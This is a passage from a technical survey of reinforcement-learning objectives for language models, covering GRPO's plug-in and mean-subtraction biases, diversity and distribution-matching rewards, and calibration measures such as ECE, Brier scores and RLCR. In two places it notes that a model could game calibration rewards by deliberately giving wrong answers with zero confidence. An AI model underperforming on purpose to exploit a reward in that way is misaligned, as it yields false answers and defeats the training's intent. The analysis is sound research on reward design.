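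Solving the two steps exactly in turn does not always converge to the optimum, although they also state that it does. Take τ = 1 and a reference model that answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Starting from the reference model, the target step gives A 20 percent and B 80 percent. The policy step multiplies 0.8 by 0.2 for A and 0.2 by 0.8 for B, which makes the answers equally likely. The next target is also 50/50, and the next policy step returns the model to 80/20. The procedure cycles between 80/20 and 50/50, while the optimum is 67/33. For τ below 1, the swings grow.

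Small policy steps avoid the cycle. When q is the best target for the current model, the gradient of the game with respect to the model equals the gradient of the original objective. GRPO makes small updates and recomputes the target each time, so it can follow that gradient if the target is accurate.

### When the same rollouts set the target

The linear form gives unbiased gradients only if u does not depend on the rollouts it scores. In practice, the target step usually computes the best u from the current group. For p², the best u for a batch is 2X̄, so rollout i contributes 2X̄Xᵢ, which is the biased plug-in gradient. The maximum of uX̄ − u²/4 over u is also the plug-in value, X̄², because the maximization fits u to the noise in the batch.

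The same thing happens in the alignment game when a trainer computes q from answer counts in a group of 16 and takes the logarithm. Mohri and colleagues, in the follow-up paper that proposes the lookup table for logarithmic rewards, also consider keeping u(z) for each prompt between visits. They prove that if the reward is a polynomial that the group can estimate exactly, the averages of the policies and of the auxiliary variables approach the equilibrium with no remaining bias. The error bound shrinks as 1/√T over T updates, so halving it takes four times as many visits to the same prompt. They note that training on datasets such as GSM8K and MATH often makes only one or a few passes, and they recommend using the target from the current group when prompts are varied.

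Training may visit each question less than once on average, as it did in some of the first paper's experiments. Three models of about 3 billion parameters were trained for 3,200 steps, two of them with two questions per step. Those two runs each made 6,400 visits to the roughly 7,500 training questions in GSM8K.

These experiments optimized agreement without using correct answers. The trainer paraphrased each question and sampled 32 rollouts for each version (24 for Phi-3, with one question per step). Coherence-GRPO pools the answers and gives a reward of 1 to rollouts that match the most common answer. Pairwise-GRPO rewards each rollout by its average similarity to the others. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, a separate text-embedding model measured this similarity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and on TriviaQA only exact matches count as correct.

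| Model | GSM8K, before | Coherence | Pairwise | TriviaQA, before | Coherence | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

Most of the gains on GSM8K are well outside the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points either way for each figure. On TriviaQA only the pairwise reward clearly helped, perhaps because a majority vote does not match correct answers that are worded differently. The only comparison is with the untuned models, so the results do not show whether the game works better than other ways of rewarding agreement.

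They also provide little evidence about plug-in bias, because the pairwise objective is an average over pairs of rollouts, which has an exact estimator without any auxiliary variable. Counting a rollout's similarity to itself is harmless here because it adds the same constant to every reward. A synthetic test in the same paper compares GRPO's group baseline with a single baseline for all prompts, but does not test the target step.

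### Penalty weights shared across prompts

Limits on average behaviour are a better fit for auxiliary variables. Suppose the average toxicity score c of a model's answers must not exceed b. Mohri and colleagues' Safety-GRPO keeps one penalty weight λ for all prompts, gives each rollout the reward −λc, and after each step updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average c in the batch − b))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while answers are too toxic and falls once they are within the limit. Every batch updates it, so it does not go stale as a per-prompt variable would. It also comes from earlier steps, so it does not depend on the rollouts it scores. Because λ is shared, the limit applies to the average over all prompts, and toxicity on some prompts can still exceed it.

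The printed algorithm has a flaw, however. It passes the rewards to GRPO, which divides them by their standard deviation within the group. Doubling λ doubles both the rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. With a single limit, λ then determines only whether the penalty applies, not how strong it is. With several limits, only the ratios between the weights matter. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the intended effect. Mohri and colleagues report no experiments with Safety-GRPO.

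## Diversity and matching a target distribution

Group-based training already draws several rollouts per prompt, so a trainer can measure how varied they are or how far they are from a target distribution with little extra compute. Turning one score for the group into a learning signal for each rollout is harder. In GRPO, giving every rollout the group's score r provides no signal, because the group's mean reward is also r and every advantage is r − r = 0. The standard deviation is zero too, but implementations add a small constant to it before dividing, so the advantages stay at zero. When Arabi and colleagues tried a shared score in a ten-step pilot run, the gradient was zero at every step.

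### Scoring subsets of the group

A shared score becomes useful once the trainer can compare several sets of rollouts for the same prompt. Drawing many separate sets would be expensive, so Orney and colleagues build overlapping sets from the same rollouts. Their method, Poly-EPO, draws n rollouts and scores subsets of k of them, with k smaller than n. Each rollout then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (mean score of the subsets that contain rollout i) − (mean score of all subsets)

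Suppose three of four rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, while the fourth is wrong and uses a different one. The trainer scores each pair by its average reward times its diversity, which is 1 if the strategies differ and 0 if they match. Pairs of correct rollouts score 0, pairs that include the wrong one score 0.5, and the mean over all six pairs is 0.25. The wrong rollout's pairs average 0.5, so its advantage is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Each correct rollout's pairs average 0.17, so its advantage is 0.17 − 0.25 = −0.08.

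To see why the method is unbiased for the expected set score, take one rollout i. Its advantage equals (1 − k/n) times the gap between the mean score of the subsets that contain it and the mean score of those that do not. The scores of subsets without rollout i do not depend on it, so they are a permitted baseline. A subset with rollout i is a set of k independent draws, and its score multiplied by rollout i's score function averages 1/k of the gradient of the expected set score. Summing over all n rollouts gives

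expected update = ((n − k)/k) × gradient of the expected set score

With 16 rollouts, there are 1,820 subsets of size k = 4. Orney and colleagues prove that a random selection of these subsets also gives an unbiased gradient, up to a constant factor. This factor only rescales the step, except when k equals the number of rollouts, n. It is then zero, and the method fails in the same way as the shared score.

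They report gains of up to 20 percent in pass@k on mathematics tests. The method deliberately rewards wrong rollouts to preserve unusual strategies until they start to succeed. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) object in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for a product of reward and diversity may not maximize reward. The four-rollout example shows how this can happen. An unbiased gradient does not prevent it, because the problem is in the objective.

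### How the group mean changes the objective

Other methods give each rollout its own reward by comparing it with the rest of the group. The rewards then differ, so GRPO has something to learn from, but subtracting their mean is no longer harmless. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out its effect for any reward that treats the other rollouts alike. If the objective is the group's average reward, the credit for a rollout is, on average and up to a constant factor:

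- exact gradient: its own reward + its effect on the others' rewards
- no baseline: its own reward
- GRPO: its own reward − (its effect on the others' rewards)/(n − 1)

The minus sign arises because GRPO in effect compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other n − 1, so a rollout that raises the others' rewards lowers its own advantage. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament between rollouts for the same prompt.

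One diversity bonus is λ times the share of other rollouts in the group that give a different answer. Two rollouts that differ raise each other's bonus equally, so the exact gradient counts the difference twice. With n rollouts per group, GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(n − 1) times, which gives the bonus (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) of its intended weight. This fraction is 0 for n = 2, 1/3 for n = 4 and 3/7 for n = 8, and it stays below 1/2 for any n.

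Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with questions that had four possible answers, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Their formula gives the following optimal answer shares, in percent, for λ = 1.

| Method | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 54 | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| No baseline | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 79 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
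| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all 12 training runs for which the theory gives a formula, the absolute errors in the four shares added up to at most 0.018.

The correction, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with n times the difference between the group's mean reward and the mean reward the group would have without that rollout. The mean without the rollout does not depend on it, so the gradient is unbiased. When the reward comes from a table of pairwise similarities, computing this mean only requires deleting the rollout's row and column. For the simple bonus above, multiplying λ by 2(n − 1)/(n − 2) has the same effect, so 4 rollouts need 3 times the coefficient. With 2 rollouts no coefficient works, because the bonus cancels out of the difference between the two rewards.

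### Rewards for standing out

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduce DARLING, which gives each rollout the reward

quality × share of the other rollouts with a different meaning

A trained classifier decides whether two responses mean the same thing. The share excludes the rollout being scored, so a rollout never counts itself. DARLING also omits the division by the standard deviation but still subtracts the mean, and this subtraction does more harm here than with a simple bonus. A rollout that differs from good answers raises their rewards. The exact gradient credits it for this, but GRPO's mean subtraction penalizes it. Gao and colleagues show that the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective when n is above 2, and that in general changing the coefficient cannot fix this.

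DARLING nevertheless worked well in its paper's experiments, which used 8 rollouts per prompt. On NoveltyBench, which tests how many different answers a model gives, ordinary GRPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING ended at 5.49. DARLING also won 55.2 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, compared with 48.7 percent for GRPO. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, DARLING produced 4.26 distinct answers to GRPO's 2.31, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 80.4 percent to GRPO's 73.3 percent.

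Gao and colleagues found the opposite with a similar reward. GRPO lost its diversity in every run, and Team-GRPO scored higher on the usefulness of the whole set of answers, by 1.16 points with 2 rollouts and 0.56 with 8. The form of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. DARLING gives no reward to a rollout that repeats what all the others mean, while the version Gao and colleagues analyse, quality × (1 + λ × mean distance), rewards even a duplicate for its quality. Product rewards are still used. *Creative Priming* (2026) trains baselines with two of them and puts the standard deviation back in the formula.

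Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, want a model to choose evenly from a list of L valid items. Their method, GAPO, gives a valid answer the reward

1 − (its frequency in the group − 1/L)

and an invalid answer −1. The frequency includes the scored rollout, and GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so all three sources of bias are present. Yet none of them moves the optimum. If all answers are valid, self-counting adds the same 1/n to every frequency and shrinks the rest by (n − 1)/n. Together with mean subtraction, it leaves about 66 percent of the push toward an even spread with 8 rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts but treats all valid items alike, so an even spread remains a resting point. This depends on the target being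 uniform. With the 80/20 target discussed earlier, the same biases did move the optimum.

Anschel and colleagues describe the reward as an entropy bonus, but its expected value is linear in an item's probability, so the underlying objective is the chance that two draws agree. After training on random lists, Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 147 different answers when asked 500 times for something such as a city, up from 24. These requests included no list, so the model had learned something more general than how to choose from one.

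### Paying for what a rollout adds

SetPO, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, avoids the tournament by adding its diversity bonus after GRPO has normalized the task rewards. It measures diversity as

E over responses y of −log(1 + m(y))

where m(y) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between y and the model's other outputs. The trainer estimates m(y) from the other n − 1 rollouts and averages the result over the group. A rollout's bonus is λ times the change in this average when the rollout joins the group. As in Team-GRPO, the score without the rollout does not depend on it, so the bonus follows the exact gradient of the expected diversity score for groups of n.

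That score still has plug-in bias as an estimate of the diversity of the model's whole distribution, but the bias is small because 1 + m(y) is always at least 1. For a model that gives four unrelated answers equally often, the score averages −0.215 with groups of 8, while the true value is −0.223.

SetPO still divides the task rewards by their standard deviation, so it does not optimize a fixed mixture of accuracy and diversity. When all rollouts for a prompt are wrong, for instance, only the diversity bonus remains, and it trains the model to vary its wrong answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, SetPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 47.2 percent with GRPO to 52.8 percent. The gain over DAPO was smaller, from 51.7 to 53.8 percent. DAPO is a GRPO variant that skips prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

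GX-Chen and colleagues drop the diversity measure altogether. Their method, ROSA, assumes that the trainer is unsure which reward function is right and has several candidates. For each candidate, a rollout's advantage is

(best reward in the group) − (best reward among the other rollouts)

and the trainer averages these over the candidates. Only the best rollout for a candidate gets credit. The second term is again a permitted baseline, so the gradient is unbiased for the expected best reward in a group of n, with no self-counting and no normalization.

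A single reward function always has an optimal policy that gives one answer, but scoring several candidates together can make variety optimal. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. With 2 rollouts per group, the best policy gives A 80 percent of the time. With 8 rollouts, it gives A only 55 percent of the time, because eight attempts will almost certainly include both answers. The group size is therefore part of the objective, as with any expected set score.

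In a test with two exactly opposite reward functions, ordinary policy gradients learned nothing because the rewards cancelled, while ROSA produced a model that satisfied each function about half the time. In another experiment, Gemma 2B learned mathematics from eight judges, of whom six, three or one had the correct answer, and ROSA was more robust than training on the judges' average reward. But ROSA needs more information than the other methods, because someone must supply the candidate reward functions and their probabilities.

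### Matching a stated distribution

Sometimes a trainer wants a particular distribution rather than variety in general, for example when a model simulates survey respondents. For this, Arabi and colleagues start from the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class can show between two distributions. The function that attains it is the witness function. For a finite list of outcomes, with each outcome similar only to itself, the squared discrepancy is

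Σ (p(z) − q(z))² = Σ p(z)² − 2 Σ p(z)q(z) + Σ q(z)²

where p(z) is the model's probability of outcome z and q(z) is the target. The witness function is proportional to p(z) − q(z), which is positive for outcomes the model produces too often.

The objective is quadratic in the model's probabilities, so pairs of rollouts are enough to estimate it exactly. The first sum is the chance that two rollouts agree, the second is an average over single rollouts, and the third is a constant. Rollout i, with outcome xᵢ, gets the witness advantage

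Aᵢ = 2 (q(xᵢ) − share of the other n − 1 rollouts with outcome xᵢ)

Suppose the target is 50 percent A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and six rollouts give A, A, A, B, C and one invalid response. For each A, two of the other five rollouts are also A, so it gets 2(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. B gets 0.6, C gets 0.4 and the invalid response gets 0. If the count included the rollout being scored, each A would get 0, even though A is under-represented among the other five.

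The proof that this is unbiased takes two steps. The leave-one-out share averages p(z), so a rollout with outcome z has an average advantage of 2(q(z) − p(z)). The score functions of all responses with outcome z average ∇p(z)/p(z). Weighting by the probability p(z) and summing gives

expected update = Σ 2(q(z) − p(z)) ∇p(z)

which is exactly the negative gradient of the squared discrepancy, for any n of at least 2.

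GRPO's mean subtraction then adds the bias toward common outcomes described earlier. If rollout i has outcome z, it lowers the advantage of each other rollout with the same outcome by 2/(n − 1). There are on average (n − 1)p(z) such rollouts, so the group mean falls by 2p(z)/n, and subtracting the lower mean raises rollout i's own advantage by the same amount. The full result is

expected update = −((n − 1)/n) ∇(squared discrepancy) + (1/n) ∇Σ p(z)²

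The last term pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. If no target probability is too small, the optimum moves from q to ((n − 1)q − u)/(n − 2), where u is the uniform distribution over the possible outcomes. Each probability thus moves further from uniform, by 1/(n − 2) of its original distance.

With two rollouts, the frequencies cancel and the optimum puts all probability on the most likely outcome. Gao and colleagues confirmed this kind of collapse on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers by country. With two samples per question and a similar matching reward, GRPO increased the squared distance to human opinion from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08.

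### Training Qwen2.5-1.5B to sample

Models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. When asked to flip a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training with the witness advantage lowered this to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target.

Arabi and colleagues trained the model on 80 targets from five families, such as binomial and Poisson distributions, with groups of 64 rollouts and 600 steps, which took about one hour on one GPU. To remove the plug-in bias, they measured excess error, the total variation distance from the target minus the average distance for a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. The table gives medians, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The first two columns leave out the Zipf family, which has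 many rare outcomes.

| Method | Training targets | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Supervised training | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2 | 28.1 |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3 | 52.8 |

Supervised training on the target probabilities matched the familiar families better but damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised run used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Supervised training might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and such a penalty.

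Methods without training helped less. Using the correct answer to choose the best sampling temperature for each new-family target lowered the excess error only to 0.478. Asking the model to list outcomes with probabilities and then sampling from the list gave 0.518 at best. Untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did worse than the untrained 1.5B model. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety regardless of the target, increased the error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

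Arabi and colleagues also tested two simpler rewards. The group-scalar reward repairs the shared score by splitting 256 rollouts for one prompt into four subgroups of 64 and comparing their distances from the target. On the training targets outside the Zipf family, it ended with a median distance of 0.55, no better than the untrained model, while the witness advantage reached 0.13. The group-scalar signal is coarse because the 256 rollouts share only four different advantages, and its objective is biased against rare outcomes, as noted earlier. For a target that spreads 10 percent of its probability over 64 rare outcomes, a model that never produces them has an average measured distance of 0.100, while a perfect model has 0.106.

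The sign reward keeps a separate signal for each outcome but discards its size, giving +1 for an outcome that is too rare among the other rollouts and −1 for one that is too common. Outside the Zipf family, it did about as well as the witness advantage, with a median distance of 0.15. On the Zipf targets, it ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 counts as too rare if it appears in none of the 63 other rollouts and too common if it appears in at least one. The reward is therefore the same for every target below 1/63, and it stays positive on average until the model assigns the outcome a probability of about 0.011.

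A second set of runs used prompts closer to real applications, with 800 about drawing coloured balls from urns and 800 from GlobalOpinionQA. The excess error fell from 0.26 to 0.03 on new opinion questions, and from 0.48 to 0.15 on the book preferences of demographic groups, a task absent from training. When the prompts did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the contents of the urn, the error still fell from 0.31 to 0.11. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, well above the noise of 0.8 points, whereas the runs on synthetic distributions had left it unchanged.

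### Quadratic diversity, entropy and the Vendi score

The witness advantage is exact because its objective is quadratic. Entropy is not a polynomial, so it has no exact estimator. Neither does the Vendi score, a popular diversity measure that also accounts for similarity. To compute the Vendi score, one builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of outputs, divides it by the number of outputs, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score behaves like a count of distinct outputs. If different answers have zero similarity, the eigenvalues are the answer frequencies and the score is the exponential of the ordinary entropy, so it is not a polynomial either.

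The practical difference is large when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model gives 100 unrelated answers equally often. Its true Vendi score is 100, but a score computed from 16 rollouts cannot exceed 16. The share of matching pairs among the same rollouts averages exactly 1/100, the true probability that two draws agree. A quadratic measure can also account for similarity between answers and still be estimated from pairs, because the average squared similarity of two outputs equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

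Quadratic measures give little weight to rare answers. For the agreement probability, the reward for an answer is −2p, so the difference in reward between answers with probabilities of 50 and 25 percent is about 28 times the difference between answers with probabilities of 1 and 0.1 percent. For entropy, the reward is −log p, and the difference between the two rare answers is more than three times the difference between the two common ones. A trainer who wants a model to explore very unlikely answers therefore has a reason to accept the bias of an entropy estimate.

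In other cases, ignoring rare answers is an advantage. An entropy bonus gives every answer some probability at the optimum, even very bad ones, and GX-Chen and colleagues list this among its drawbacks. A quadratic bonus can reduce the probability of bad answers to zero. In the four-answer example, the exact gradient with λ = 0.5 leads to shares of 75, 25, 0 and 0 percent.

If users see k outputs at a time and the goal is for those outputs to be varied, their expected Vendi score is a legitimate objective in itself. Subset scoring then gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

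### Whether the bias matters in practice

A biased surrogate might train a model as well as an unbiased one. Arabi and colleagues provide some evidence for this by varying the group size while keeping 256 rollouts per step. The table shows how much of the excess error on new families each reward removed. Its second column is the upper limit, 1/(n − 2), on how far mean subtraction moves the witness advantage's optimum in total variation.

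| Group size | Largest shift | Prompts per step, witness | Error removed, witness | Error removed, group-scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.167 | 32 | 39.4% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 16 | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| 32 | 0.033 | 8 | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| 64 | 0.016 | 4 | 34.4% | 29.8% |
| 128 | 0.008 | 2 | 35.8% | 24.6% |
| 256 | 0.004 | 1 | 31.1% | not tested |

The witness advantage did at least as well with small groups, where its bias is largest, as with large ones. It beat the group-scalar reward by about 9 to 14 points at every size tested, but the confidence intervals overlapped each time. Its lead may come from using more prompts per step, because the group-scalar runs used only one. When the witness advantage was also limited to one, it removed 31.1 percent, close to the group-scalar results.

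However, error on new families is a poor measure of this kind of bias. More than half of the original error remained after training, and in most of these runs that was far more than mean subtraction could explain. In a separate experiment, training on a single geometric distribution removed 33 percent of the error on new families, even though the model ignored the parameters in its prompts and was accurate only near its training value. A model can apparently improve on this test without closely matching the stated distribution. On new parameters of familiar families, where accuracy is higher, the witness advantage beat the group-scalar reward in all three runs, by a median distance of 0.21. The difference in prompts per step also affects this comparison.

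To isolate the effect of the bias, Gao and colleagues calculate which coefficient makes GRPO perform best for product rewards like DARLING's and compare the result with the true optimum. On average, the best coefficient achieves 96 percent of the optimal objective with 8 rollouts and 89 percent with 4, but only 11 percent with 2. Developers who tune the diversity coefficient with groups of 8 may therefore never notice the bias, but tuning cannot correct it if they use groups of 2 to save compute.

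## Calibration of stated confidence

When a model states a confidence q that its answer is right, that confidence becomes the target for its accuracy, whereas in distribution matching the trainer knows the target in advance. The model is calibrated if, at every level q, a share q of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. A trainer can only estimate these shares from graded answers.

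### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n graded answers into bins by confidence, commonly 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. For a calibrated model, every bin sits at the kink of the absolute value, so sampling noise alone produces a gap. As in the earlier "heads" example, the gap averages 0.098 in a bin of 16 answers where confidence and true accuracy are both 0.5. For a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its answers evenly over ten bins, the ECE averages about 0.07 with 200 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

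Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a model states 0.82 and 0.88 equally often, and is right 88 percent of the time when it states 0.82 and 82 percent of the time when it states 0.88. Both levels fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the binned estimate misses the error of 0.06 at each level. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, binning never raises the calibration error and can hide almost all of it. For one ImageNet classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. But finer bins hold fewer answers, which increases the sampling bias.

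Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the net effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by fitting curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and simulating data from those curves, so that they knew the true calibration error. The standard ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, because image classifiers give most of their answers with high confidence.

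They also proposed a measure that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that a model's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. They used calibration error to choose among three ways of correcting each classifier's confidence. With the new measure, they chose the best one for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three using the standard ECE. Even so, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2 percent with the new measure.

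### Squared gaps and pairs of answers

Squaring the gap removes the kink, and the bias then has an exact correction. If the true accuracy in a bin is a, the measured squared gap is too high by a(1 − a)/n_b on average. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues take from meteorology, subtracts

measured accuracy × (1 − measured accuracy) / (n_b − 1)

In the bin of 16 answers, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.0156, so their difference averages zero. This corrected estimate is again the jackknife for a square. It needs at least two answers per bin, and it measures the full calibration error only if the model states a limited number B of confidence levels.

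Without the correction, each level adds a bias of order 1/n, for a total of order B/n. The correction removes these biases, and much of the remaining noise cancels across levels. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of answers needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows as √B instead of B, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the corrected estimate can be negative, and taking its square root to recover a gap in probability makes it biased again.

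Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, avoid bins altogether. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For right-or-wrong answers, their squared kernel calibration error is

E[(c − q)(c′ − q′) k(q, q′)]

where (q, c) and (q′, c′) come from two independent answers and the kernel k measures how similar the two confidences are. At given confidences, the product averages the true gap at q times the true gap at q′, so nobody has to estimate either gap separately. The average over all pairs of different answers is a U-statistic and therefore unbiased.

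With a suitable kernel, this error is zero only for a calibrated model. But its size depends on the kernel and has no natural unit, so Widmann and colleagues use it mainly to test whether a model is calibrated. If k is 1 for identical confidences and 0 otherwise, the formula weights the squared gap at each confidence level by the square of that level's frequency. To weight by the frequency itself, as the binned measures do, the formula would have to divide by an estimated frequency.

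The pairwise form can also serve as a training loss. Rollout i would get the reward

−2 (cᵢ − qᵢ) × average over other rollouts j of (cⱼ − qⱼ) k(qᵢ, qⱼ)

Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time when it states 0.9, and all the other rollouts in the comparison also state 0.9. With k = 1 for equal confidences, a wrong answer gets −0.36 on average and a correct one gets 0.04. The overall average is −0.08, which makes the model less likely to state 0.9.

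The two rollouts in a pair must answer different prompts. For example, a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states a confidence of 0.5, is always right on half of the prompts, and is always wrong on the rest. But two of its rollouts for the same prompt are either both right or both wrong, so the product of their calibration errors (confidence minus correctness) is always 0.25. Same-prompt pairs therefore measure whether confidence matches the success rate on each prompt, which is stricter than calibration. Using only pairs from different prompts also makes GRPO's mean subtraction harmless, because a rollout then doesn't affect the other rewards in its group.

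A calibration loss alone is not enough, because a model can minimize it by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, or by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

### Training classifiers on calibration losses

Researchers first added such losses to the training of ordinary classifiers. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, combined a kernel calibration error with the usual classification loss in minibatches of about 100. Their squared estimate also pairs each example with itself. With their kernel, its average over batches of size n is

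((n − 1)/n) × squared kernel error + (1/n) × E[(c − q)²]

The extra term does little harm, because truthful confidence minimizes it too, as shown below. But the loss is the square root of this estimate, which adds another bias. In the experiments, the method reduced calibration error while keeping many high-confidence predictions. On CIFAR-10, the trained network made 72 percent of its predictions with 99.7 percent confidence. With temperature scaling, which corrects all confidences after training using a single number, 40 percent of predictions had 99.6 percent confidence.

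*Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) made the ECE trainable. Ordinary bins have a zero gradient because a small change in confidence leaves an example in the same bin. The paper instead assigns each example partly to every bin, with more weight on nearby bins. Its losses cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82 percent, with a relative drop in accuracy of 0.7 percent. The accuracy of a soft bin is still a ratio of two batch averages, so the estimate is biased. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* replaces the bins with a smooth density estimate and reduces the bias to order 1/n², but the computation it requires grows as n².

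Roelofs and colleagues warned that training on uncorrected estimates from batches smaller than about 1,000 could be a mistake. The later success of such losses does not settle whether they were right, because the networks started out overconfident, and far from the kink even a biased gradient usually points in the right direction. Also, the loss that helped most in the comparison by Karandikar and colleagues rewards certainty on correct predictions and uncertainty on wrong ones, rather than estimating a calibration gap.

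### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule grades each stated confidence against the outcome in such a way that the true probability gets the best average score. The standard example is the Brier score, (q − c)². If an answer is correct with probability p, its average is

E[(q − c)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest at q = p. The score needs only one answer at a time, so its average is a plain expectation and its minibatch gradient is unbiased.

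Now let a(q) be the model's accuracy at confidence q. Over all answers, the Brier score splits into two parts:

E[(q − c)²] = E[(q − a(q))²] + E[a(q)(1 − a(q))]

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared calibration error. The second, the refinement term, is small when the model's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Both parts contain the square of a(q), a conditional expectation, and neither is easy to estimate. The squares cancel when the parts are added, leaving q² − 2q a(q) + a(q), which is linear in a(q), so the Brier score avoids the bias.

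A trainer who uses the Brier score cannot aim at calibration alone. Suppose two models are each right on half of all questions. The first always states a confidence of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.25. The second states 0.9 on half of the questions and is right on 80 percent of them, and states 0.1 on the rest and is right on 20 percent of them. Its squared calibration error is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.17, which is better than the first model's despite the worse calibration.

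This conflict disappears if the model can adjust each confidence level freely, because changing q to a(q) always lowers the score. A model that cannot do so may stop at a compromise. Setting a limit on the calibration error or giving it extra weight still requires one of the nonlinear estimates above.

### Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward

Reasoning models usually train on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does nothing to discourage confident guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence. The reward in their method, RLCR, is

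c − (q − c)²

For an answer that is correct with probability p and given with confidence q, this reward averages p² − (q − p)². The average is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, that answer would not always be best. With truthful confidence, the average reward would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero, for a reward of zero.

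Since c² = c, the RLCR reward also equals 2qc − q², which is the earlier auxiliary-variable formula for a square with u = 2q. The stated confidence acts as the auxiliary variable, and the model learns to predict it from the prompt and its own reasoning, so training does not need to repeat prompts. A correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence, so before any normalization RLCR gives hard prompts less weight, while MaxRL gives them more.

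Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary correctness training, both alone and with a second model trained to predict whether each answer is right. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

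| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

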